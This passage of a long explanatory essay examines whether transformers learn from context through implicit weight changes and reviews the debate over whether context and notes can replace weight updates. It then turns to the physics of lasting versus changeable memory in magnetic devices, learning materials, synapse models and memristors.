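Multiplying one column by one row gives a matrix of rank one, which is the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix. Dherin and colleagues prove that this change is also the smallest that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and that it has no effect on inputs perpendicular to $A$. In the example, the vector $(0, 1)$ comes out as $(0, 1)$ with or without the change.

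Real transformers have skip connections, which also carry the output of attention around the MLP. Dherin and colleagues account for these by also adding the context vector to a bias, a constant that the block adds at the end, and they apply the result layer by layer to a whole stack. In a ten-layer transformer they trained to infer linear functions from examples, the outputs with context matched those with altered weights to about one part in a million.

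Their original analysis covered only the last token and the first block. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to every position in the text, to later blocks, and to the arrangement of skip connections and normalisation that is usual in practice. If $f$ is the complete input to the MLP without the context and $g$ is the input with it, the change to the weights is

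$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,(g - f)\,f^{\top}}{\|f\|^2}$$

which has the same form as before. They confirmed it on a five-layer transformer, for one step of token generation.

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to working language models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. The blocks in these models often have no bias to adjust, so the researchers changed a scaling factor instead. In one test, they prompted versions of Google's Gemma 3 with one and four billion weights to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. Models with altered weights and no prompt produced nearly the same probabilities as the original models with the prompt.

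### When context amounts to a step of training

In a simplified transformer, context can have the same effect as an ordinary training step. Standard attention uses a function called softmax to convert its comparisons between queries and keys into proportions that add up to one. Linear attention omits softmax, so its output is a sum of values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query.

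Suppose the context contains examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of an unknown linear function, and the model has to predict the answer for a new input $x$. Let the keys be the example inputs, the values be the answers and the query be $x$. Up to a scaling factor $\eta$, linear attention returns

$$\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

We can train a linear model $\hat{y} = w \cdot x$ on the same examples by gradient descent, starting from $w = 0$ and minimising half the sum of squared errors. One step with learning rate $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for $x$ is again $\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$.

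For example, let the input $(1, 0)$ have the answer 2 and the input $(0, 1)$ have the answer −1, and set $\eta = 1$. The training step produces $w = (2, -1)$, which predicts 1 for the input $(1, 1)$. Linear attention computes $2 \times 1 + (-1) \times 1 = 1$, the same prediction, without storing $w$ as a weight.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a construction of this kind and then checked whether training would find it. They trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples each, and the result behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) contains a proof that, for data of this type, a single linear attention layer can do no better. Dherin and colleagues recover the same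 training step from their own formula by choosing suitable weights.

The match with ordinary training is less certain for deep models with softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only part of how in-context learning works, and Dherin and colleagues think an exact match is unattainable for general nonlinear networks.

### Why the equivalence is not proof of learning

The equivalent weight change differs from one query token to the next. In the 2×2 example, take a second token with $A = (0, 1)$ and the same context vector, $(0, 0.5)$. The model with context produces $(0, 1.5)$ for this token, but the weights altered for the first token produce $(0, 1)$. The correct change for the second token has 0.5 in the bottom right corner instead of the bottom left. One matrix could work for both tokens, but a language model handles far more tokens than its vectors have dimensions,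 and in general no single matrix works for all of them.

Goldwaser and colleagues therefore recalculated the weights for every token of the Mars forecast. Each time, their procedure first ran the original model on the full text to determine what the altered model should produce, so it still needed the text that the weight changes were meant to replace. They also point out that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and that in theory changing only the last layer would be enough, so the equivalence does not show which weights, if any, hold what the model learned from the text.

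Dherin and colleagues looked for a single change, called a "thought patch", that works approximately for every query. They fitted it to between one and 100 sample queries in a one-layer transformer. With more samples, the patched model's results came closer to those of the model with context, even on new queries. Saving such a patch would turn context-based learning into weight-based learning, with some loss of accuracy.

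In normal use, though, no computer carries out the weight change. Dherin and colleagues call it "implicit" because it belongs to a different calculation that would have given the same output. An auditor who compared the model's files before and after the conversation would find them identical.

The formula also applies to prompts from which the model learns nothing. If a user types a line of random letters and then asks for the plural of the invented word "hent", the letters alter the vectors that attention passes on, and the formula converts this into a weight change, even though the letters contain no information about the plural. Dherin and colleagues note that the result holds for any prompt, and even for a network with random, untrained weights.

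They also show that the changes from successive tokens take the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this follows mostly from algebra. Any sequence of changes to a matrix can count as gradient descent on some measure of error if one can choose a new measure at each step. The process resembles training only if the measure is related to the task.

In one experiment, researchers gave a one-layer transformer examples of a linear function as context, and separately trained its MLP weights on the same examples. Error on new inputs fell in a similar way both times, and the implicit weight changes from the context pointed in similar directions to the explicit changes from training. The fall in error is evidence of learning, at least on a very simple task, because it measures performance on something the context was supposed to teach.

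Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, make the same distinction when they define learning from context. A model's output can depend on a prompt without any learning. Under their definition, learning requires the context to contain evidence that lets the model improve its later decisions on the task. The reward test by Wang and colleagues meets this standard, but an equivalent weight change does not without further evidence.

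### Where the lesson is kept

All these systems must still hold what they learn in some state other than the weights, and they keep it only as long as that state lasts.

| System | What carries the lesson | When the lesson is lost |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM of Hochreiter and colleagues | Signals in memory cells | At the reset after each sequence |
| Bandit player of Wang and colleagues | Recurrent activations | At the start of each new problem |
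| Agent of Duan and colleagues | Recurrent activations | At the start of a new task, but not between attempts at the same task |
| Linear attention | A running sum over the examples, or their text | When both are gone |
| Standard transformer | The text, or the keys and values computed from it | When both are gone |

In one of Duan and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to find a target in an unfamiliar maze, and then find it again from the start. They preserved the agent's activations between attempts, since resetting them would have forced it to search the maze all over again.

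Software can rebuild a transformer's KV cache from the text because the weights that compute it do not change. In the notation of von Oswald and colleagues, each key and value is a fixed matrix times a token's vector, $k_i = W_K e_i$ and $v_i = W_V e_i$. The vector $e_i$ comes from the token and its position at the first layer, and from the layers below at later layers, so software can recompute the cache layer by layer.

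The cache can't contain more information about the lesson than the text does, although it takes up far more space. In the model Qasim and colleagues measured, a 1,000-token lesson takes up 136 megabytes in the cache but only a few kilobytes as text.

Linear attention can manage with much less. It can add each example's contribution to a single matrix,

$$\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

and then discard the example. The matrix stays the same size however many examples arrive, but in general nobody can recover the examples from it. If the text is gone, deleting the matrix destroys the lesson. Irie and Gershman (2026) describe networks with matrix states of this kind as having "fast weights", which change with every input, alongside slow weights that control those changes. Whether such a network has fixed weights then depends on which numbers one calls weights, but either way the matrix has to persist.

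Run and Ding point out that old evidence in the context may mislead a model when the environment changes, and may become useful again if earlier conditions return. A model with fixed weights has to infer from the context itself which evidence still applies.

These constructions show that a network can learn, in the functional sense, without changing its weights. They do not show how much a model can learn this way, and in particular whether context and notes are enough for it to learn a whole new subject.

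## The dispute over whether context and notes can replace weight changes

A network with fixed weights can work out a linear function from examples or find the better of two slot machines, but researchers disagree about whether context and notes are enough for it to learn a whole subject. In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that they are not, and several critics replied in the discussion that followed. Both sides accept that learning from experience requires some persistent state, and that text can serve as that state for small lessons. They disagree about how much a model can learn this way, and how efficiently.

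### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes distinguishes building new knowledge from keeping track of information. A note can tell a new employee which supplier to call, but no set of notes could give a 15-year-old the expertise that comes from twenty years in a profession. Byrnes's main examples of real learning are the human brain and programs that teach themselves to play games. Both the brain and these programs make lasting changes to their own connections or weights, and build on what they have already learned.

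The argument has four premises:

1. A model that trains by imitating a learner copies what the learner does, not the process by which the learner improves.
2. Once the model's weights are fixed, it would have to reproduce in its activations what the learner achieves by changing its own weights millions of times.
3. A model produces each token in one forward pass, which is a single run through its layers. The number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another within a pass.
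4. Every pass starts with the same weights, so earlier text, including the model's own notes, helps only if those weights can make sense of it.

Byrnes concludes that understanding of a new subject has to be in the weights, and that longer contexts and better notes cannot replace it.

Byrnes illustrates the first two premises with a deep Q network, a program that learns Atari games by trial and error. Suppose a developer trains a transformer to predict the program's moves during its first million steps of learning, then freezes the transformer's weights. Byrnes expects the transformer to play about as well as the program did during those steps, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves and find strategies that were absent from its training data. An ideal imitator could do so by searching through all possible programs until it found the right learning algorithm. That search would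 take unlimited computing power, whereas training only finds the best imitation that a transformer can compute.

Byrnes accepts that a model might imitate what a person learns in one minute, and cites the finding by von Oswald and colleagues that context can replace a few steps of training. At one step per layer, a network with 100 layers could fit 100 steps into a forward pass, but the game-playing program needs millions of steps.

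### The linear algebra experiment

Byrnes proposes a test in which a developer trains a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, including everything that depends on it. The developer then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and asks it hard questions that the books do not answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

The reason is that the concepts depend on each other. A typical sentence in such a book explains how an elementary matrix relates to a row operation, which means nothing to a reader who knows neither term. A human student cannot understand it at first either, but after some weeks of study her brain has changed and she can. If she could send her notes back to herself at the start of the course, she would still need weeks to learn what they meant. The model's weights, however, are the same on the last page as on the first.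 Byrnes thinks that even the working notes of Arthur Cayley, who developed matrices in the nineteenth century, would not help it.

### Whether written reasoning removes the limit on steps

In a transformer, each layer reads only what the layer below produced, so information from layer 7 at one token cannot reach layer 4 at a later token within a forward pass. One critic replied that a model can get around this limit by writing. The model uses all its layers to choose a token, which is then fed back into the first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 100,000 layers in sequence.

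The route back to the bottom can carry little information, though. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, so 1,000 tokens can carry at most about two kilobytes. The critic accepted this limit but thought a capable model could choose its words well enough to work within it.

Byrnes answered that the model's own reasoning is only more text, in effect an extension of the textbook. The book probably already explains that a matrix can represent a transformation. If the model could not understand that explanation in the book, it will not understand it in its own notes either. Byrnes maintains that no text could explain eigenvectors within one forward pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra.

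This answer assumes that a pass has to get from the raw text to understanding the whole idea, but a pass may only need to complete one small step. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number. Given the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the vector (1, 1), a model that can do only arithmetic can follow the textbook's rule for multiplication and write down 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, then 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. In a later pass, it can work out that (3, 3) is three times (1, 1), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector.

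Byrnes would not call this understanding. Byrnes grants that a language model could emulate any computer program by writing out its steps, but without understanding what the program was doing. Spelling everything out also soon becomes impractical. If each definition in a subject uses three simpler concepts, replacing every term in a concept ten levels up would produce $3^{10}$, or 59,049, elementary terms. A mathematician avoids this by treating a familiar concept as a single unit. The main disagreement is over whether a model can do the same with a concept it has met only in its context.

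### Whether the KV cache can play the part of weights

The same critic suggested that a model might form such a unit by writing a clear explanation of a matrix. Processing the explanation leaves keys and values in the KV cache, and later tokens can attend to them whenever the concept comes up, much as they would use knowledge in the weights. Dherin and colleagues found that context acts on each token like a change to the weights, which gives this comparison some support.

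Another participant pointed out that the cache is less useful to early layers. Its entries at the first layer contain nothing from the surrounding text, and richer representations appear only in later layers. Suppose a model with 100 layers needs 40 of them to compute a representation of what a matrix is from an explanation. Only the remaining 60 can use the result, and they also have to process eigenvectors and the rest of the question. If training had put the concept into the weights, the model could use it from the first few layers.

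The critic agreed with this description of the cache, but a model might still learn to write explanations that its early layers can absorb quickly, such as analogies to things it has already learned. It could also write several explanations and use whichever worked best.

Another proposal was to let the first layer read the last layer's output from the previous token. Even if the first layer's weights encoded nothing about new concepts, as a sceptic might object, they would only need to encode a method of learning, while the activations came to represent the subject. The LSTM of Hochreiter and colleagues already works this way on a small scale.

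Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could, in principle, imitate another network with a billion weights as it learns. But Byrnes doubts that training would find such a solution, and expects that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the original learning algorithm. The claim that understanding must be in the weights is therefore a prediction about what training can find and how much computation the result would need, and nobody in the discussion provided measurements of either.

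### Whether training can teach a model to learn from its notes

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, as well as by imitation. Critics argued that as tasks become longer, reinforcement learning will favour models that learn during the task and leave themselves useful notes. Byrnes extended his argument to reinforcement learning, because a model with fixed weights would still have to carry out the whole learning process in its activations and text.

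Some critics cited experiments in which a transformer trains on the record of another program's learning and then seems to learn new tasks by itself. Byrnes objected that the transformer may only have copied the strategy the other program ended up with. Someone who watches a friend struggle with a game for an hour can then win quickly without having become a better learner. A fairer test would cut off the record before the other program reached its best performance, then check whether the transformer kept improving past that point. Byrnes found no such result in the papers the critics cited. One critic claimed to have found one, but had misread a graph and withdrew the claim.

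The agents that Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues trained on bandit problems learned from reward with fixed weights, but the new problems they faced came from the same family as the training problems. These results show that training can produce a learning method for a narrow range of tasks, which is much less than Byrnes's example requires.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that defends notes, outlines a way to train models directly to write and use them. After a task, the model writes short memories, which stay in its context, and longer documentation, which it can look up. New copies of the model then attempt further tasks with these notes, and the reward depends on how well all the copies do, minus a penalty for long memories. About 89% of the later tasks would be similar to the original, 1% would repeat it exactly, and 10% would be unrelated, so that the model also learns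 when to ignore its notes. The essay only sketches this method and reports no experiments on it.

### The practical case for long context and notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a model can learn on the job without weight changes. Suppose its context holds a million tokens, and it keeps half of them free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, it fills the other half in 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can take over the notes, shorten them, and perhaps use a longer context.

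People cannot work like this, because they read slowly and can keep only about ten things in mind at once. Byrnes's comparison with a student therefore shows that people need lasting changes in the brain to learn linear algebra, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can hold several textbooks in its context.

The essay expects gains in intelligence to come from the next model release rather than from notes, so the developer still changes the weights, but less often. Byrnes asks what would happen without any releases. In one example, a group of geniuses spends the equivalent of 100 years sealed in a data centre and emerges with new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes thinks that language models with long contexts could not do this, though they might still work well in a company for 50 days.

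Many jobs may not require inventing a new subject. One critic argued that even AI research already has well-developed concepts in statistics, programming and machine learning, so a system might automate it without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. Byrnes partly agrees. Someone who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task by combining familiar ideas, and Byrnes would not count this as learning. Under the functional definition, the same task involves learning if the system doing it works better later in the day because of what it found earlier.

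Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests this more modest kind of learning by having models play an obscure board game ten times, with only the last two attempts counting. Software regularly compresses the context, so particular details are sure to be kept only if the model writes them in its notes. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing the final score with that of a model that gets only two attempts. In July 2026, practice made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

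An outside audit in July concluded that the setup understated how well the models learn. Epoch AI accepted much of the criticism but kept most of the setup. The later gains suggest that more capable models use notes better. But the models had the rulebook from the start, and a card game about exploring a wilderness involves few new concepts.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* presents both sides of the dispute. Notes may do the job of weight changes by another method, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. On the other hand, learning from context probably recombines representations that a model already has, while weight changes could create new ones. However, providers save computing power by serving many users with the same weights, and they would lose much of that saving if weight changes gave every user a different set.

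### Experiments that come close to the test

Byrnes said that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. Several experiments resemble parts of it.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 500 documents with knowledge that was almost entirely missing from their training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. In a separate check without the documents, the success rate was below 1%, so the models must have learned from what they read. They did worst on tasks that required finding a law in experimental data or working within a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of these on average.

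The low scores do not show that the models failed to understand, because a task has about 17 requirements on average and missing one means failure. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but passed only 22.55% of the tasks. When it missed exactly one requirement, it was usually a local rule, such as a prescribed label, rather than a fact. Having the model list such rules first and then check its draft raised the pass rate to 28.14%, with no change to its weights. Still, an invented legal system uses ordinary legal concepts, and GPT-5.1 is about a year old.

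*In-Context Algebra* (2025) removes familiar meanings more thoroughly. It trains a transformer on groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two, like the hours on a clock under addition. Each sequence assigns symbols to elements at random, so a symbol has no meaning outside that sequence. The transformer still learned to predict products it had not seen, including some it could not have copied, and did better with more examples in its context. But it had been trained on many groups, so its weights could contain the general idea of a group, which makes the task closer to reading a familiar subject in unfamiliar notation than to learning a new one.

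The model in *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) was never trained on real text. Its training data shared only statistical properties with language, so it had to infer the patterns of natural language from its context. This is evidence against the idea that text must be meaningless to a model unless its weights already contain the relevant concepts. But a model that can infer patterns in a language may still be unable to answer hard questions about a subject the language describes.

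Models trained only on old text come closest to Byrnes's design. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931. They gave such models a few Python functions as examples, then allowed 100 attempts at each programming problem. The models did far worse than equivalent models trained on modern data. All their correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to an example. For instance, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, a model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly but steadily with scale.

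This supports Byrnes's prediction only weakly, because the test supplied a few examples rather than a textbook. It is also hard to keep later text out of old training data, and the 1930 model had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Any leaked text about computers would have made the programming test easier, so it cannot explain the poor results, but it might explain some successes. Text from before 1931 also covers matrices, so these models could not be used for the linear algebra test itself.

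A model may also be too weak in general for the test to be informative. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion weights that scored 27.9% on a set of difficult science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. Its context holds 8,192 tokens, far too few for a textbook. If such a model failed to learn linear algebra, it might be because it cannot learn much from any text.

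Two smaller studies tested whether models could reach a new idea without any explanation of it. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained models of up to 124 million weights on arithmetic problems in which zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. The models could not solve problems with zero until they had trained on tens or hundreds of examples. Earlier training on ordinary language roughly halved the number they needed. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) trained a model with 110 million weights only on texts that placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced fragments that resembled the idea of a moving Earth, but no coherent argument for it. Both studies concern inventing an idea, which is harder than reading about it in a textbook, and neither compares learning from context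 with learning in the weights.

A decisive experiment would start with a large, capable model trained on data without linear algebra. One copy would get linear algebra textbooks in its context, with room to write notes, and another would train on the same books. Removing the subject from the training data would be difficult. Zeng and colleagues had to discard more than half of their documents to remove numerals and mathematical symbols, and linear algebra is also used in much of physics, engineering and computing.

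### The mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026

In March 2026, Byrnes supported the argument by observing that language models had not given mathematicians useful new concepts, despite their other achievements. That autumn, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If their weights stayed fixed, reasoning in text can take a model much further than Byrnes's comparison with a minute of human learning suggests.

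It is not public whether any weights changed during those runs. A finished proof does not show whether they did, because a developer could have trained the system on its own failed attempts before it found the answer. Byrnes's argument allows for that kind of weight-based learning. Proof-checking software can also provide reliable feedback from outside the model, an advantage human mathematicians lacked for most of history.

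A model with fixed weights can solve an open problem without learning an unfamiliar subject. Zeng and colleagues make this point about earlier successes in mathematics competitions, where models had trained on large amounts of similar material. The systems of autumn 2026 also started with extensive mathematical training, and a new proof can rely mostly on old concepts. Their discoveries are better evidence for the critics' claim that a model can do important research using concepts already in its weights. To count against Byrnes's main claim, a system would have to develop several interdependent new concepts and use them fluently, with its weights fixed throughout.

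## Physical experiments on changeable and lasting memory

A physical device has to store what a system has learned, whether as weights or text, and heat disturbs every device. If a small disturbance is enough to rewrite a memory, one can also erase it by accident. This creates a trade-off between reconfigurability, or how easily a memory can be changed on demand, and persistence, or how long it keeps its content when left alone.

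### The barrier model

The simplest case is a grain of magnetic material that stores one bit. Its magnetisation is stable in two opposite directions, which stand for 0 and 1, and an energy barrier of height $E$ separates them, like a hill between two valleys. Heat jostles the magnetisation at random with a typical energy of $kT$, where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Occasionally a large fluctuation carries it over the barrier and flips the bit. The average time before this happens is

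$$\tau = \tau_0\, e^{E/kT}$$

where $\tau_0$ is roughly the time between one chance to cross and the next. According to *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (2012), a grain in a hard disk gets between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$ chances per second, so one nanosecond is a reasonable value for $\tau_0$. A bit that should last a second then has to survive a billion chances. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, so it needs a barrier of about 21 $kT$.

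| Requirement | Barrier needed |
|---|---|
| One bit for a second | 21 $kT$ |
| One bit for an hour | 29 $kT$ |
| One bit for ten years | 40 $kT$ |
| A billion bits for ten years, with about one error in total | 61 $kT$ |
| An archive for a million years, with one error per 100,000 bits | 63 $kT$ |

The chip and the archive need higher barriers because a retention time is only an average. After ten years, about 63% of bits with 40 $kT$ barriers will have flipped at least once. For a chip with a billion bits to have only one error in that time, each bit must last a billion times longer on average, which adds another 21 $kT$. This agrees with the figure of about 60 $kT$ for a gigabit chip in *A Perspective on Electrical Generation of Spin Current* (2022). The figure for the archive comes from *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium* (2013), which also describes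 a faster way to test a million-year claim. Heat speeds up the errors, so a year at 380 K (about 107 °C) would be enough.

Writing a bit means deliberately pushing it over the same barrier. In one common type of magnetic memory, both the current and the time needed for a write rise in proportion to the barrier, according to *A quasi-analytical model for energy-delay-reliability tradeoff studies during write operations* (2012). Extending a bit's life from one second to ten years, a factor of about 300 million, therefore only requires doubling the barrier, which doubles the current and the time for each write.

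Even so, the difficulty of writing limits how small a hard disk's grains can be. A grain's barrier is proportional to its volume, so halving its diameter cuts the barrier to an eighth. A grain that started at 60 $kT$ would then have a barrier of 7.5 $kT$ and would keep its bit for about two microseconds. Manufacturers can compensate with a material that resists reversal more strongly, but *Thermally induced error* (2011) points out that conventional recording heads can't write on the material if its resistance is too high.

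The formula assumes that the bit has one main route over the barrier and that $\tau_0$ is known. *A Topological Spin on Racetrack Memory* (2026) describes a simulated magnetic structure with a barrier of about 93 $kT$. If $\tau_0$ were one nanosecond, the formula would give a lifetime of nearly $10^{24}$ years, but the paper does not predict retention because neither $\tau_0$ nor the competing routes are established. $\tau_0$ can also vary with the barrier. *Entropy-reduced retention times in magnetic memory elements* (2020) found such a case and concluded that a fixed value was not justified there.

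Without a barrier, a stored value can fade. Yorke (2026), in *Reconfigurable Nonlinear Photonic Networks for In-Situ Learning and Memory Formation*, simulated optical weights that lose a fixed fraction of their value at each step unless a reward renews them. Without reward, a weight halves in 69 steps at the fastest loss rate in the study, 1% per step, and in about 69,000 steps at the slowest, 0.001%. The system could hold a memory without continual reward only when its elements had two stable states. Yorke chose the parameters to illustrate the idea and did not model a particular device, so this is weak evidence about real hardware.

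### Lowering the barrier only while writing

Devices can partly avoid the trade-off if the barrier is low during a write and high the rest of the time. In heat-assisted magnetic recording, a laser heats a tiny spot on the disk, which makes the grains there easier to reverse. The head writes the bit, and the spot cools before heat can undo the change. *Impact of intergrain spin transfer torques due to huge thermal gradients* (2017) describes another method, which gives each grain a magnetically soft part where reversal can begin. This reduces the field needed for writing but keeps the barrier against heat.

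Heating only partly solves the problem, because a bit is vulnerable while its barrier is lowered. *Bit Patterned Magnetic Recording* (2015) discusses disks that store each bit on a separate magnetic island. Without heating, thermal stability limits these disks to about 2 or 3 terabits per square inch. With heating, published estimates of the limit range from 4 to 20 terabits per square inch, and the limit can come from errors during writing rather than gradual loss afterwards.

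Thermodynamics allows a lasting memory to be changed with little energy. Erasing a bit must release at least about 0.7 $kT$ of heat, known as Landauer's limit, however high the barrier is. In practice, devices use more energy when they force a bit over the barrier without lowering it first. A device can combine easy writing with long retention if writing requires something that rarely occurs by accident, such as a focused laser beam.

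This also limits what the barrier model implies for AI systems. A language model's weights and notes may be stored on identical drives, with the same physical barriers. If the notes change every minute and the weights never do, the software and its permissions cause the difference.

### Materials that learn

Some materials change through use, without a device like a disk head to write the changes, and researchers have trained them to behave in new ways. *Learning without neurons in physical systems* (Stern and Murugan, 2022) reviews this work and distinguishes two sets of quantities in such a material. Physical quantities, such as the positions of its parts, respond at once to a force or a voltage. Learning quantities, such as the stiffness of its bonds, change more slowly and alter how the material responds next time. In one experiment, researchers held an elastic network in a desired shape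 while its strained bonds softened, and afterwards the network deformed in the desired way. In another, circuits of variable resistors learned to classify iris flowers from measurements of the flowers.

Many materials have memory without having learned anything useful. A glass, for example, can retain a trace of the temperature at which it aged. Stern and Murugan argue that learning requires "selective and functional memory with a retrieval mechanism". The material must retain the features of its training that matter and discard others, because storing every detail would prevent it from handling new cases. What it retains must also affect its behaviour when the relevant stimulus arrives, so a trace that a scientist could find by inspecting the material is not enough.

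They also describe failures at both ends of the trade-off. Materials forget as their parts degrade, which can free capacity for new tasks. But if training uses up a material's ability to change, the material may keep what it has learned and be unable to learn anything else.

Guo, Anisetti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Associations in Reconfigurable Particle Packings via Local Cyclic Driving*, tested whether a material can store an association while its parts rearrange themselves. They simulated a two-dimensional packing of soft particles. During training, they repeatedly pushed two input particles up and down in opposite directions, and forced two output particles elsewhere to move sideways in opposite directions. They then pushed only the inputs and measured how closely the outputs followed the trained directions, scoring a perfect match as 1 and no relation as 0.

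Untrained packings scored about 0.40, and simple training lowered this to 0.37. The trained packing had settled into an arrangement that held only while the outputs were forced to move. When Guo and colleagues left the outputs free in every fifth training cycle, the score rose to 0.50. Reducing the force on the outputs during training and shortening the range of the forces between particles raised it to 0.60, and enlarging the input particles raised it to 0.80. These scores are averages over 100 runs.

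In the best version, the contacts that had broken or formed by the end of training amounted to about 120% of the original number. When the packing was using what it had learned and only the inputs moved, the change was about 1%. Guo and colleagues describe this as a learnable regime between a frozen one, where too few contacts change for the packing to learn, and a yielding one, where the contacts would never settle.

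Some associations were much harder to store. The packing naturally tends to move two outputs on the same side together, and when the task required them to move in opposite directions, the best training raised the score by only about 0.2. The simulation also contained no heat, and in the barrier model every memory lasts forever at zero temperature. These results therefore show that a packing can rearrange and still store an association, but not how long a real packing would keep it.

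A barrier can also protect old learning from new learning. In *Remembrance of Tasks Past in Tunable Physical Networks*, Chatterjee, Guzman and Liu (2025) simulated networks of adjustable resistors that learned two tasks in sequence. In each task, the voltage across one pair of points had to match the voltage across another pair. Normally, every resistor changed during each task, and learning the second almost completely erased the first. The researchers then made each resistor ignore any training signal below a threshold. In their main example, this cut the joint error on both tasks by a factor of up to 100, and only 15% to 20% of the resistors had to change.

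The threshold works because training signals weaken with distance, so each task mostly changes the resistors near its own inputs and outputs. But it keeps each task from reaching the lowest error it could reach alone, and a threshold that is too high prevents learning. The method also requires spare resistors, and the tasks must be in different parts of the network.

### Synapses with one timescale or many

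A brain has to protect its memories from new ones as well as from random disturbance. The review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) gives a simple model of the problem. Suppose $N$ synapses can each be weak or strong, new memories arrive at a rate $r$, and each memory changes any given synapse with probability $q$. A memory starts with a signal proportional to $qN$. Later memories overwrite it at random, so after time $t$ the signal has fallen to about $qN e^{-qrt}$. The other memories also create noise of about $\sqrt{N}$. The signal sinks below the noise after a time of about

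$$t_{\max} \sim \frac{\ln(q\sqrt{N})}{qr}$$

When synapses are less likely to change, memories last longer but start weaker. With a million synapses, and ignoring constant factors, a memory starts 1,000 times stronger than the noise if every memory changes every synapse it can ($q = 1$), but it is lost after about seven more memories. Having 100 times as many synapses would extend this only to about nine. With the original million synapses and $q = 0.01$, a memory survives about 230 others but starts only ten times stronger than the noise.

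In 2005, Fusi and colleagues proposed the cascade model, which gives each synapse a hidden depth as well as a strength. When a strong synapse receives another signal to strengthen, it stays at the same strength but moves one level deeper, where later signals are less likely to weaken it. The same applies to weak synapses that receive further signals to weaken. Shallow synapses change easily to store new memories, while deep ones preserve older memories. As a result, the memory signal fades roughly as a power of time, which is much slower than exponential decay.

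Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved on this by letting fast and slow processes within a synapse influence each other. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength, and an experience adds or removes liquid there. The change spreads slowly along the row, and the later beakers help hold up the level in the first. With equal beakers and tubes, the signal fades as $1/\sqrt{t}$, but a long memory needs many beakers. Benna and Fusi got the same slow decay with far fewer by making each beaker twice as large as the one before and each tube half as wide. Five such beakers replace 31 equal ones. Each added beaker makes the slowest timescale about four times longer, so ten are enough for roughly a million time steps.

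The table shows how the models scale, with constant factors ignored.

| Synapse | Initial strength relative to noise | Memory lifetime | Lifetime with a million synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One timescale, changes easily | $\sqrt{N}$ | $\log N$ | 7 memories |
| One timescale, rarely changes | Constant | $\sqrt{N}$ | A few hundred |
| Cascade | $\sqrt{N}$ | $\sqrt{N}$ | About 1,000 |
| Coupled fast and slow processes | $\sqrt{N}$ | Almost $N$ | Approaching a million |

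The lifetime in the bottom row follows from the decay law. A signal that starts at $\sqrt{N}$ times the noise and fades as $1/\sqrt{t}$ falls to the noise level when $t$ is about $N$.

These calculations assume that an ideal observer can read every synapse and that memories are random and unrelated. The lifetimes are therefore upper limits, since a real brain has to read its memories through other neurons. The second assumption matters more for artificial networks, where successive lessons often overlap. The 2024 review reports only limited success in applying the cascade model to deep networks and suggests this mismatch as a possible reason.

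### Pairing a fast device with a persistent one

A memristor is an electronic component whose resistance depends on the signals that have passed through it, so it can serve as an artificial synapse. In *Material-Timescale Matching in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks for Continual Myoelectric Decoding*, Kipelkin (2026) used measurements of six real memristors to simulate networks that recognise hand grasps from electrical signals in the forearm. These signals change from day to day as the electrodes move and muscles tire. The data came from ten people, who each performed seven grasps in ten sessions over five days, and the networks adapted to the sessions in order.

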